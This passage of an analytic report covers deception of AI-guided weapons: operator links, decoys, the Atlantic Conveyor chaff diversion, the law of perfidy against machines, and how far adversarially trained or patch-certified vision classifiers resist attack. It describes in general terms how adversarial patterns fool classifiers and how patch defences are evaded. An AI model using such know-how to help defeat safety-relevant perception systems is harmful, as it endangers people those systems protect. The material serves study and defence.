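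A link also lets an operator call off an attack after approving it. The operator may notice the decoy's flaws late, or hear from the crew of a second drone that the howitzer has not moved for a week. An unsupervised weapon can abort only for reasons that its developers anticipated and its sensors can detect.

The link also carries video back, so the army can learn what its weapons are attacking. In Kosovo, the picture from a Maverick missile stopped when the missile left the aircraft, so Haun had to watch for an explosion from a distance. Some other weapons, such as the GBU-15 guided bomb, sent video until impact. Haun reported most strikes as hits rather than kills, and says a mission report is "at best an informed guess" without better sensors or an observer on the ground.

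Even with video, operators may not learn what they hit. A camera on the bomb could not have shown Haun what was inside the barn. Russia had drone video of the wooden HIMARS launchers, yet George Barros of ISW told the Washington Post that its forces may have counted hits on decoys as hits on real launchers. Someone has to examine the video afterwards and be willing to report that an expensive missile hit a decoy.

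Without a link to the drone, the army may have nothing to examine. It knows how many drones it launched and that they did not come back. If the enemy seems to have as many howitzers as before, decoys could be the reason, but so could air defences, navigation errors or faulty warheads. A second drone or a satellite may photograph some of the wreckage, though the enemy may remove it first. Meanwhile, the software will repeat the same mistake on every flight.

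A drone that explodes without sending anything back gives its developers no recordings to train on. The defender learns much more, as Metinvest does from the wreckage of its decoys. The developers need similar information to respond, because CSIS says that recognition models require continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy changes its methods. CSIS gives the example of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, then updates the sensors remotely.

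### When software may be the better judge

CSIS argues that onboard recognition software can notice things an operator would miss, because it doesn't tire and can pick up subtle differences that reveal decoys and camouflage. This is plausible when the operator is tired and watching several screens, especially if the software also analyses heat data that the operator sees only as a grey smudge. The software also applies whatever threshold its developers set, while an officer under pressure to find HIMARS launchers may become less careful without noticing.

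But the same CSIS study lists decoys among the most pressing challenges for recognition systems and says they confound both algorithms and operators. The study is based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and it gives no test results to support the claim about spotting decoys. Software can learn to recognise a decoy's flaws only if its training images include similar decoys or its developers teach it the difference another way.

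The aircrew trials tested people and the printed-pattern experiments tested software, using different objects at different distances, so their results can't be combined to show which is harder to deceive. Burgert and colleagues tested people and neural networks on the same photographs, but these showed everyday objects rather than decoys. A direct test would give operators and software the same drone video of real vehicles, decoys and patterned vehicles, with only the few seconds a real attack allows. It would count the missed targets and false attacks for each.

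Such a test should also measure how well the operator and the software perform together. An operator who is worse than the software overall could still be a valuable check if the two make different mistakes, but even a better operator would add little if the same decoys fooled both.

A stronger objection to relying on the operator is that an operator behind a jammed link can't check the target. If a drone first sees a truck after losing contact, it can attack without approval or leave the truck alone. Requiring approval would then prevent an attack on a decoy, but also on a real truck carrying ammunition to the front. The army might fire artillery at the road instead, using shells that also can't check their targets.

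This argument doesn't apply to every drone that loses its link. Most Ukrainian terminal-guidance modules only follow a target that a person has already picked, so much of their reported gain doesn't require giving up the operator check. In some jammed areas, a fibre-optic cable or a satellite terminal can also preserve the link. The case for letting software choose alone is strongest for targets that come into view only after contact is lost, such as trucks on a road deep behind the front, where an army also has the least chance of finding out what its drones hit.

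## Can deception turn a weapon on people it should spare?

A deceived weapon still carries its warhead. If it hits a plywood decoy, its owner loses a drone or a missile. But it may instead hit civilians or friendly forces, even if the defender only wanted it to miss. In principle, a defender could also steer it into them deliberately, perhaps to discredit the army that launched it.

Attackers regularly waste weapons on decoys. The best-documented accidental diversion dates from the Falklands War of 1982, and several drones probably went astray in a similar way in 2026. No public evidence confirms a deliberate case, although Ukraine has accused Russia of diverting the drones that strayed into the Baltic states.

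### The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, two Argentine jets fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British naval group that included the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the navy was using to support helicopters. Twelve men died, according to the Royal Navy (2021).

The British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1983) that the group had taken standard protective measures, including chaff. It said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area.

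Gordon Brooks, a former officer of the ship, later pieced together a fuller sequence of events from ships' logs, declassified reports and witnesses' letters in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022). By his account, the jets released the missiles within 30 miles of their target and turned away. The missiles first flew on inertial guidance. The frigate Ambuscade, which lay close to their path, fired three chaff shells to one side to create false targets. Both carriers turned their bows towards the missiles to reduce their radar echo, and Hermes also released chaff.

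The missiles' radars would have switched on about five miles from where Hermes was supposed to be. Brooks thinks they probably locked on to chaff for a moment, although operators aboard Hermes reported a lock on their own ship. The missiles then flew through more chaff behind Ambuscade, lost their lock and had to search again. Hermes was ahead of them, bow-on and trailing chaff. The Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship, was also ahead but side-on, and at least one missile homed in on it.

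The Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff launchers, because there had been no time to fit them. Its planned defence was to point its stern at the missiles, which meant steering a course of 130 degrees. Hermes ordered it onto 040 degrees instead. Brooks suspects that somebody garbled an instruction to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have brought the ship from 170 degrees to the correct course. The group's commander, Admiral Woodward, told Brooks he would not have authorised turning the ship into danger.

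Woodward believed that the pilots had fired at Ambuscade, while Brooks concludes that they were probably aiming at Hermes. The missiles' brief lock on chaff is inferred from what witnesses saw. But according to Woodward, Brooks and a secret briefing for the prime minister, the missiles searched for a new target after they passed Ambuscade's chaff. The chaff probably diverted them, and the mistaken turn made the Atlantic Conveyor easier to find.

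Chaff seems to have deceived the British too. Invincible fired six anti-aircraft missiles, probably at the chaff from Hermes, and they exploded close enough to deafen people on the carrier's bridge.

The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship that nobody had chosen as a target. But Hansard (1982) lists ammunition and military helicopters among its lost cargo, so Argentina could lawfully have attacked it.

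### Weapons that fly on

A drone that hits a plywood decoy howitzer is destroyed, but a missile that passes through chaff still has fuel and a warhead, and continues to search. Camouflage has a similar effect, because a drone that fails to recognise a truck flies on and may find something else.

The search equations show how much this difference matters. In the earlier example, civilian lorries were at first the only false targets. The table adds a case in which camouflage cuts the weapon's chance of recognising the real target from 90% to 30%. The inputs are again invented.

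| What the defender does | Chance of attacking the real target | Chance of attacking a lorry | Lorries attacked per 100 real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 23% | 33 |
| Adds decoys | 29% | 12% | 42 |
| Camouflages the real target | 24% | 34% | 144 |

Decoys and camouflage protect the real target about equally well here. But decoys use up weapons that might otherwise have reached a lorry, while camouflage leaves weapons searching among the lorries for longer.

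Something like this may have happened at Rēzekne in Latvia, where a Ukrainian drone hit empty oil tanks in May 2026. *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, an analysis on the law and security website Just Security, raises the possibility that Russian jamming forced the drones to rely on onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian terminal for a similar Russian one. Some commentators had also suspected AI, but there is still no evidence that these drones carried recognition software.

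On 29 May 2026, a drone hit a residential building in the Romanian town of Galați and injured two civilians. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* reports that Romania's president identified it as a Russian Geran-2 and thought Ukrainian air defences had probably hit it and changed its path. Russian president Vladimir Putin suggested the drone might have been Ukrainian. If the Romanian account is right, damage rather than deception diverted the drone, but the defender's responsibility for where it came down raises much the same legal problem.

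### Steering a weapon onto civilians

Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, gives a fictional example of deliberately turning a weapon on civilians in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An occupying army guards a town with AI-controlled sentry guns. On market day, a vendor hands out turtle figurines whose shells carry an adversarial pattern. The guns classify the turtles as rifles and kill dozens of villagers on their way home. The outcry forces the occupier to withdraw the guns, as its enemy intended.

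Kwik took the turtle from the real experiment mentioned earlier and argued that the massacre was already possible with 2024 technology. The published field tests suggest it would be harder. A figurine in someone's hand across a street fills only a few pixels of a gun camera's image, and printed patterns lost their effect as they shrank in the picture. The enemy would also need the gun's classifier or a good substitute. But making a detector report things that weren't there was the easiest effect to achieve in the RAND tests, and an enemy who wants a scandal needs the trick to work only occasionally.

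Some opponents of autonomous weapons cite the risk of deception as a reason to ban them. An enemy may be able to mislead a weapon without anyone noticing, because its sensors can react to things that people can't see or would ignore. A person who comes across a funeral understands what is happening, but software can apply only what its developers anticipated or its training covered. With no human in control, the deception may stay hidden until the weapon has struck.

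Some of the scenarios for this argument are more plausible than others. In one, a mark that people can't see makes the software classify a military vehicle as protected, but the patterns that worked outdoors were large printed sheets that anyone could see. In another, false navigation signals guide a weapon into a chosen building, which would be much harder than pushing it into the wrong area. In a third, soldiers walk on their knees to deceive weapons that spare children. They would have to know that the software used height to recognise children, and a camera looking straight down can hardly measure height.

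In the most realistic scenario, an army changes its tanks' heat signature to resemble that of buses, which requires no knowledge of the enemy weapons' software. The other side notices that its weapons are failing to attack tanks and reprograms them to attack anything that looks like a bus. Iraq and Russia have already tried something like the first step with their disguised supply vehicles. The deception here endangers civilians only because people on the deceived side decide to accept more doubtful targets.

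The argument for a ban is strongest for tricks that fool only machines, such as the turtles, but these tricks also have the least support from field tests.

The worry that a deception could stay hidden after the attack is better founded. In Kwik's scenario, the occupier works out what happened because it controls the town and can examine the victims' belongings. An army whose drones strike far behind enemy lines without a communications link might learn of such a massacre only from the enemy's photographs, which it would have good reason to doubt.

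### Lawful ruses and perfidy

The main rule on deception is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It allows ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so inflatable tanks and zebra stripes are lawful.

Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it to someone else, with intent to betray that belief. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Typical examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

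The law bans killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy, so the outcome of a deception matters as well as the method. Price (2020), in a legal article on cyber operations, gives the example of soldiers who advance under a white flag only to delay the enemy. This fits the definition of perfidy but doesn't break that rule. It is still illegal, because the law also bans any improper use of a flag of truce or of recognised emblems such as the red cross.

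An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks the law whether the truck deceives a pilot or a drone. A supply truck that looks civilian is a harder case. The law lists pretending to be a civilian as a perfidious act, but a driver who uses the disguise only to survive the journey has not killed, injured or captured anyone with it. If soldiers inside the truck used the disguise to get close and open fire, the violation would be much clearer.

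### Can a machine's confidence be betrayed?

Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence" and to what he believes, and lawyers disagree about whether this can cover a deceived machine. The dispute began with computer networks. In one example, an enemy kills an officer using malware that the officer's pacemaker accepts as a genuine update from the manufacturer. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought this was perfidy, while a minority held that confidence requires a human being.

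Price sides with the minority, arguing that computers process information but don't hold beliefs, and that an "adversary" in Article 37 is someone who can be killed, injured or captured. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime supports this reading, since it requires the perpetrator to have gained the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also argues against widening the rule, partly because other rules already protect civilians and medical units from attack.

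Velenczei (2025) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, writing that the capacity of AI to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible, under current understandings". But Velenczei thought this left a gap in the law that lawyers should re-examine.

A year later, Velenczei joined Kwik and Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, in arguing that existing law covers the deliberate deception of one AI system by another. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits the codes of a humanitarian mission. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire. The convoy then launches attack drones, which kill the defenders.

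White, Kwik and Velenczei propose to judge a machine by its behaviour rather than its beliefs. Software counts as relying on a sign of protection if it treats an object as protected and so holds back an otherwise lawful attack. In support, they argue that there is a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully an army programs its weapons to spare ambulances, the easier those weapons are to exploit with false ones. If the law allowed this deception, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore signs of protection, and real ambulances would be in greater danger.

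Price is more convincing on the rule's wording, particularly for criminal trials, where a court can't easily read "persons" to include software, but White, Kwik and Velenczei better explain what the rule is for. Their example also involves a person, who programmed the weapon to spare medical convoys because they expected the enemy to use medical signals honestly. An enemy who fakes a convoy betrays that expectation even if nobody is watching at the time. Price would probably reply that the rule requires a person to have relied on the particular false signal.

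Adversarial patterns make the question harder, because they may display no protective sign. Kwik imagines soldiers wearing patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. The designers of the glasses know that the tank doesn't shoot, but they can't see the label its software assigns. White, Kwik and Velenczei would decide such cases by what the designers knew and intended. On that view, zebra stripes would remain a ruse even if some classifier mistook a striped truck for an ambulance, as long as the painters only wanted the truck to go unrecognised.

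### Must a defender think about where the weapon lands?

A defender who hijacks an enemy drone and fires it at civilians has attacked them, but hiding behind a smokescreen is not an attack. Adversarial patterns and false signals usually fall between these cases because they influence the weapon without giving the defender full control of it. Kwik points out that each side can then plausibly say it had too little control to take precautions.

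Kwik's framework sorts countermeasures into five strategies according to what the defender knew and intended, and determines for each whether it counts as an attack. In the turtle story, the enemy wanted civilians to die, so handing out the figurines was itself an unlawful attack on civilians, even though the occupier's guns did the shooting. The framework gives a less clear answer when neither side could foresee the result, for example when false messages disrupt a swarm whose drones react to one another unpredictably.

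William Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, responded to this work in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, 2026). He starts from how far the defender interferes with the weapon. He sees a strong case that a defender who takes complete control of the weapon and uses it to cause harm has become the attacker. If the defender only deflects the weapon, without directing it at anything else, the side that fired it normally remains the attacker. Boothby says many cases in between are difficult, calls these thoughts preliminary and hopes Kwik's further research will clarify them.

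Under both approaches, spoofing a drone onto a chosen hospital would probably count as an attack by the spoofer. The approaches may lead to different conclusions when a defender pushes drones away from a port knowing that a town lies in that direction. Boothby's reasoning suggests that this is still deflection, while Kwik's makes the defender's knowledge relevant. Kwik's approach is more useful for protecting the town, but it is harder to prove what the defender knew than to prove that the defender interfered with the drones.

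Article 58 of the same protocol also requires each side, including the defender, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible. An army that puts a plywood howitzer next to a school risks drawing a missile there. Decoys are lawful, but that doesn't justify the choice of site. Ambuscade's crew, by contrast, had minutes to act and was protecting other ships as well as its own.

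Article 58 doesn't cover people in a neighbouring country, but other rules do. Just Security's analysis of the Baltic incidents concludes that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty if its electronic warfare sent the drones there, even unintentionally. Foreseeability matters under the law of neutrality, and the drones that strayed in March should have alerted Russia to the risk before the Rēzekne strike in May. The analysis calls this a close case, because armies are entitled to defend against attack, but sides with the neutral states.

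It is much less certain whether an unintended diversion also breaks the ban on using force against another state. *Drones Over Europe* leans towards requiring some form of intent and is wary of treating foreseeable harm as enough. Russia and Ukraine each know that the other's defences sometimes deflect their drones towards other countries. If foreseeable harm were enough, either country might be guilty of using force against its neighbours whenever it launched a drone. When the article appeared, no state had accused Russia of breaking this particular ban at Galați.

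These conclusions may not apply to every defender. Russia started the war, so it can't claim self-defence against Ukraine's lawful self-defence. A country that diverted an aggressor's missiles might have a better excuse for unintended damage in a neighbouring country.

### What an attacker must do when it expects deception

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. They must also refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. With an unsupervised weapon, people have to make most of these judgements before launch. Boothby leaves open whether an army that relies on AI can carry out these duties properly.

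An army that expects deception has to judge an attack by its likely results, not by its results in trials. In the table above, camouflage reduced the attack's military advantage and increased civilian harm, so an attack that was proportionate against bare trucks may be unlawful against camouflaged ones. Planners who know that the enemy spoofs navigation signals also can't assume that a drone will stay inside its search area.

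An attacker cannot avoid the problem by remaining ignorant either. If Russia was on notice after the March incidents that its defences were sending drones into the Baltic states, so was Ukraine. Ukraine could still lawfully attack Russian military targets, but its planners had to allow for the chance that some drones would come down among Latvians or Estonians.

### Who answers for the harm?

Both sides may bear responsibility. If Kwik is right, the people who handed out the turtles attacked the villagers, but the occupier still chose to guard a market town with guns that fired without a person's approval. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2022 article in the Israel Law Review, argues that it might be fairer to attribute an autonomous weapon's conduct to the state that fields it, as if the weapon were the state's agent. The state would then find it harder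 to blame the machine, though attribution alone wouldn't establish that the state had broken a rule.

Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because a court has to identify a person who committed the crime. Boothby asks whether that would be whoever fired the weapon or whoever interfered with it. Boothby also asks whether criminal law could deal with a case in which one side's AI chose the target and the other side's AI diverted the attack onto civilians.

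Even when a deception is unlawful, it may be hard to prove. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that proving a deliberate deception will probably require forensic access to the system responsible and an understanding of how its designers built it. Investigators also need the deceived weapon's sensor data, which may not survive the explosion, and the army that misled the weapon has good reason to keep its own records secret.

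## Can machine-learned perception be made robust to hostile inputs?

Developers can make a classifier much more resistant to a kind of change they have defined in advance, such as a small patch or faint noise across the whole image. No published method protects it against everything an enemy might try, and most defences make it less accurate on ordinary images.

### Average error and worst-case error

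Developers usually test a classifier on images they kept out of training and measure the share it gets right. This estimates how well the classifier will do on new images from the same source. An enemy, however, looks for images that the classifier gets wrong and then uses them repeatedly.

Suppose one in every 1,000 paint patterns makes a classifier miss a truck. In a test on trucks with randomly chosen patterns, the classifier scores 99.9%. An enemy who has a copy of the classifier and tries 1,000 random patterns has a 63% chance of finding one that fools it, and a chance of over 99% after 5,000 tries. The enemy can then paint every truck that way, and the classifier will miss them all. The calculated search that produces adversarial patterns is usually much faster than random guessing.

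The difference can be written as two averages. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, for an image x with the correct label y. An ordinary test measures

average of L(x, y)

while performance against an enemy depends on

average of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over every allowed change δ.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change. A defence that works under one threat model may fail under another.

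*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, demonstrates an attack on a common image-recognition model. The model first labelled a photograph of a university building a castle, with 85.8% confidence. After changes to the photograph too small for people to notice, it labelled the building a triceratops, with 99.9% confidence. The attack needed only published techniques and a free online graphics processor.

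### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training alters each training image to make the loss as large as the threat model allows, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered image correctly. Repeating this over the whole training set trains the model to ignore that kind of change.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four of the strongest models trained this way. The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

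| Model | Size (millions of weights) | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out that a model can overfit to the attack used in its training, which is why testing with several matters. Even the best model in the table loses 17 percentage points to changes that a person would barely see.

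Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with conventional ones. The 30 ImageNet models classified ordinary photographs correctly 73% of the time on average, 8.5 percentage points less than conventional models of the same design. One slightly outperformed its conventional counterpart, so the loss isn't inevitable. Adversarial training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as conventional training, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

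For a weapon, the bigger problem is the threat model, which assumes that an attacker changes each pixel by no more than 4 in 255. Branches or stripes on a truck change many pixels by far more than that. Developers can add striped trucks to the training set, but then they have to retrain the model after each new disguise.

Adversarially trained models still classify objects differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of these models disagreed, so that one might answer "military plane" and the other "garbage truck". When 60 people chose between the two labels, each of the four models agreed with them about half the time. The design guarantees an average of half across the models, because whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice.

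Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67% of the time, while participants' answers matched one another's 81% of the time. An enemy who varies shapes instead of adding noise may therefore still find objects that a person would recognise but such a model would not.

### Proofs against a patch of limited size

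Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is PatchCleanser, which protects against a single patch of limited size anywhere in the image. It blanks out parts of the image with square masks, arranged so that any such patch fits completely under at least one of them.

To certify a test image, developers apply every possible pair of masks and check that the classifier gives the correct label each time. If it does, no patch that fits under one of the masks can change the final answer. When an attacker adds such a patch to a certified image, one mask covers it completely and leaves the same picture as masking the clean image, so the classifier answers correctly whatever second mask the software adds. If any other mask produces a wrong answer, at least one second mask will cover the patch and restore the correct answer. The software can therefore identify the correct answer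 as the one that stays the same under every second mask.

PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). It correctly classified 83.9% of images without a patch, almost as many as an undefended model.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, 75.5%, in *CertMask*, using only one round of masks. But their rule for combining the answers seems to leave a gap. Every patch lies under exactly k masks, and when the answers disagree, the software returns a label that appears exactly k times. Suppose there are 36 masks and k is 6. A patch could make the classifier answer "tractor" under six of the masks that don't cover it, and the software would return "tractor" even if the other 30 answers were all "truck". An attacker may find it difficult to control the answers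 that precisely, but a guarantee has to rule it out. PatchCleanser's lower figure is therefore safer to rely on.

Masking works badly when a small detail distinguishes one category from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs when paired with normally trained classifiers. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Retraining the classifiers on masked signs raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60%.

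The improvement was smaller with real patches. They cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to 76.6%, and adding PatchCleanser lowered it slightly further, to 74.6%. Retraining raised the defended classifier's accuracy to 85.7%, but its accuracy on clean signs was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary, undefended classifier. Saxena and colleagues inserted all the patches digitally and designed them against the undefended model, so they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. A classifier that distinguishes types of howitzer could have the same difficulty as one that classifies signs, if the types differ in a small part that a mask can hide.

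These percentages also describe test images that developers know to be clean, whereas a drone in flight has to classify images that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify an image if a patch has changed the classifier's original answer. Their method uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these images. It achieved 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide. A weapon that attacked only with such a certificate would fail to attack many real targets.

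Computing power is another obstacle for a cheap drone. The traffic-sign version has to check 666 combinations of masks per image, so certifying every frame of video at 30 frames a second would mean running the classifier almost 20,000 times a second. A drone could instead check just a few frames before it locks on.

The guarantee also covers only one patch of limited size, so an attacker can get around it with a larger pattern or several patches. Zebra stripes, for example, cover the whole truck. Researchers have evaded masking defences by splitting a pattern into scattered pieces that no single mask can cover. Even a single sheet can be too big for the guarantee. The 1.2 m sheets in RAND's desert test would fill far more than 2% of a picture cropped to the jeep.

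### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ten kinds of vehicle has to divide its confidence among those ten, even when the image shows something else. Reznik and colleagues note that such models learn to tell categories apart, but not necessarily to separate them from arbitrary objects. This is why an image that means nothing to a person can receive a high score.

Developers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs. One approach has the network compute a list of numbers from each image and measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. Another alters the image slightly and checks whether the network's answer changes. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that raises an alarm if masking any part of the picture changes the label.

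These checks also raise false alarms on ordinary images. When Saxena and colleagues put one mask over the centre of clean traffic signs, their smaller classifier made errors on 50–59% of them. An alarm that goes off whenever masking changes the classifier's answer would therefore have gone off for about half or more of the clean signs.

Attackers can also design patterns that do not trigger a defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) assembled 94,000 images with 94 types of patch and found that attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass existing defences. Those that used complex or partly random models resisted such attacks better. Natural-looking patches were hard to defend against because they differed from the patches in the defences' training data. Training on the new collection improved existing defences by about 15% on a standard measure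 of detection. How well a defence found the patch did not reliably predict whether the detector could still find the object underneath.

An alarm that flags strange-looking inputs helps a weapon less than it would help many other systems. If the weapon holds fire whenever a truck looks strange, the troops who painted the truck have succeeded in protecting it. The alarm is more useful for preventing false attacks, such as one on a patterned sheet in a field that the classifier labels as a tank. It does little against a good plywood howitzer, which looks familiar because its makers copied a real one.

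### Larger models and more sensors

In the table of adversarially trained models, the two largest were the most accurate on both ordinary and attacked photographs. Size may not be the only reason, because ResNet-101, the smallest, also had a shorter and simpler training programme. Larger models need more computing power, which is scarce on cheap drones.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND considered splitting the training data among several models and keeping the spares in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. When they split the data three ways, each model was right about only 10–12% of images under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on everything, because each had seen fewer examples. They also scrambled the pixels before classification in a way an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but cut ordinary accuracy by 20%.

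Zhang and colleagues had more confidence in combining models that process the same scene at different magnifications, because a printed pattern tends to work at only one scale. They also recommended combining different types of sensor. A model that receives both camera and heat images can learn to treat a truck with a cold engine as suspicious, but only if its training includes cold decoys. Otherwise it may rely mostly on the camera images, because they were enough to classify the training examples correctly.

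### What GARD delivered

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined beforehand. GARD was meant to explain why models are vulnerable, produce defences against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

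Its public results are mostly tools for research and testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists four:

- Armory, a virtual platform on which researchers can run repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors
- a Google collection of deliberately simple defences, or "test dummies", on which researchers can practise finding flaws.

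The toolbox already existed, and GARD's researchers developed it further, according to DARPA (2021).

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD's last year. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's chief AI office had received some of its tools. He gave no figures for how well the defences worked, and even the best available ones could fail often.

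DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a later programme, explains that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to create a team that attacks military ground vehicles and aircraft that have onboard AI, in realistic exercises. DARPA planned 24 months for this work (*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025). BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for it, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in February 2026 (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*).

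### Which attacks deserve attention?

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the published attacks. Lohn warned in 2020 that defenders appeared to be losing and that developers often can't patch a model's weaknesses as they would ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but a trained model's mistakes come from how millions of weights work together. Lohn writes that even the best-trained models have a "seemingly infinite supply" of imperfections.

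Two years later, Zhang and colleagues, including Lohn, concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects were impractical in war and that simpler methods of concealment often worked better. They added that once an army detects an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial.

The two positions are compatible, because an update can remove one weakness and leave the others. If an enemy has to discover each new pattern by trial and error, frequent updates may be enough. They help much less if the enemy has a copy of the model and can compute a replacement pattern overnight.

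Raff and colleagues go further than RAND and argue that most companies don't need robust models at all. They calculate when such a model makes fewer errors than an ordinary one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one, the robust model is better only when

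A × p > z.

An ordinary model that is 95% accurate and faces 1% attacks can therefore afford to lose only 0.95 points of accuracy.

Real robust models also fail under attack. If R is the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs, the break-even point becomes

p / (1 − p) = z / R.

In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked images and classified about 47% of attacked images correctly. At those rates, adversarial training reduces total errors only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 2%.

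If an army disguises a third of its trucks, that share is well above either figure. But the 47% applies to faint noise, and the result would differ for branches or stripes. The break-even formula supports robust training for weapons only if that training works against the tricks the enemy uses.

Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants to falsify a medical diagnosis, for example, can alter the patient's record more easily than the scan. They cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge (white-box attacks).

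Raff and colleagues make exceptions for two situations, when someone has stolen the model or its data, and when the developer has to hand the model to users who can take it apart. Their example of the second is Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. Researchers who studied the software found text that its makers had used to mark safe programs, and adding that text to malware made the product accept the malware. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. Attack drones resemble this case because the enemy may recover their classifiers too.

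Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that someone who has already broken into a computer system can often tamper with the AI more easily than compute an adversarial image, and so may not need to fool the camera. Smith and Ingram also describe research on models with hidden faults that appear only when developers compress the models for small processors. Drone makers often have to do this, so they should test the compressed version as well as the original.

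RAND's argument about simpler methods should give a weapon's developer only limited reassurance, because if netting hides a truck better than a computed pattern does, the enemy will use netting and the drone will still miss the truck. Developers should therefore test a classifier against branches, mud, tyres and plywood as well as computed patterns. Both Lohn and Zhang's team also recommend using the wider system to guard against deception, for example through additional sensors and human review.

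### Driving and security screening

People also want to deceive other systems that interpret images. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, lists the military, law enforcement and online content filters among the areas most immediately affected. The harm from the same weakness in a classifier can vary widely, depending on who controls the input, how soon someone notices an error and whether anyone can reverse the result.

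| Use | Who controls the input | How soon people notice an error | Whether they can undo the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised attack drone | The enemy controls its vehicles and decoys | Perhaps never | No |
| Self-driving car | Mostly people with no wish to deceive it | Often within seconds | Sometimes, by braking or steering |
| Baggage scanner | The passenger who packed the bag | Minutes for a false alarm, perhaps never for a missed weapon | Yes for a false alarm, often no for a missed weapon |
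| Antivirus software | The author of the malware | Anywhere from minutes to months | Partly, by restoring files from a backup |

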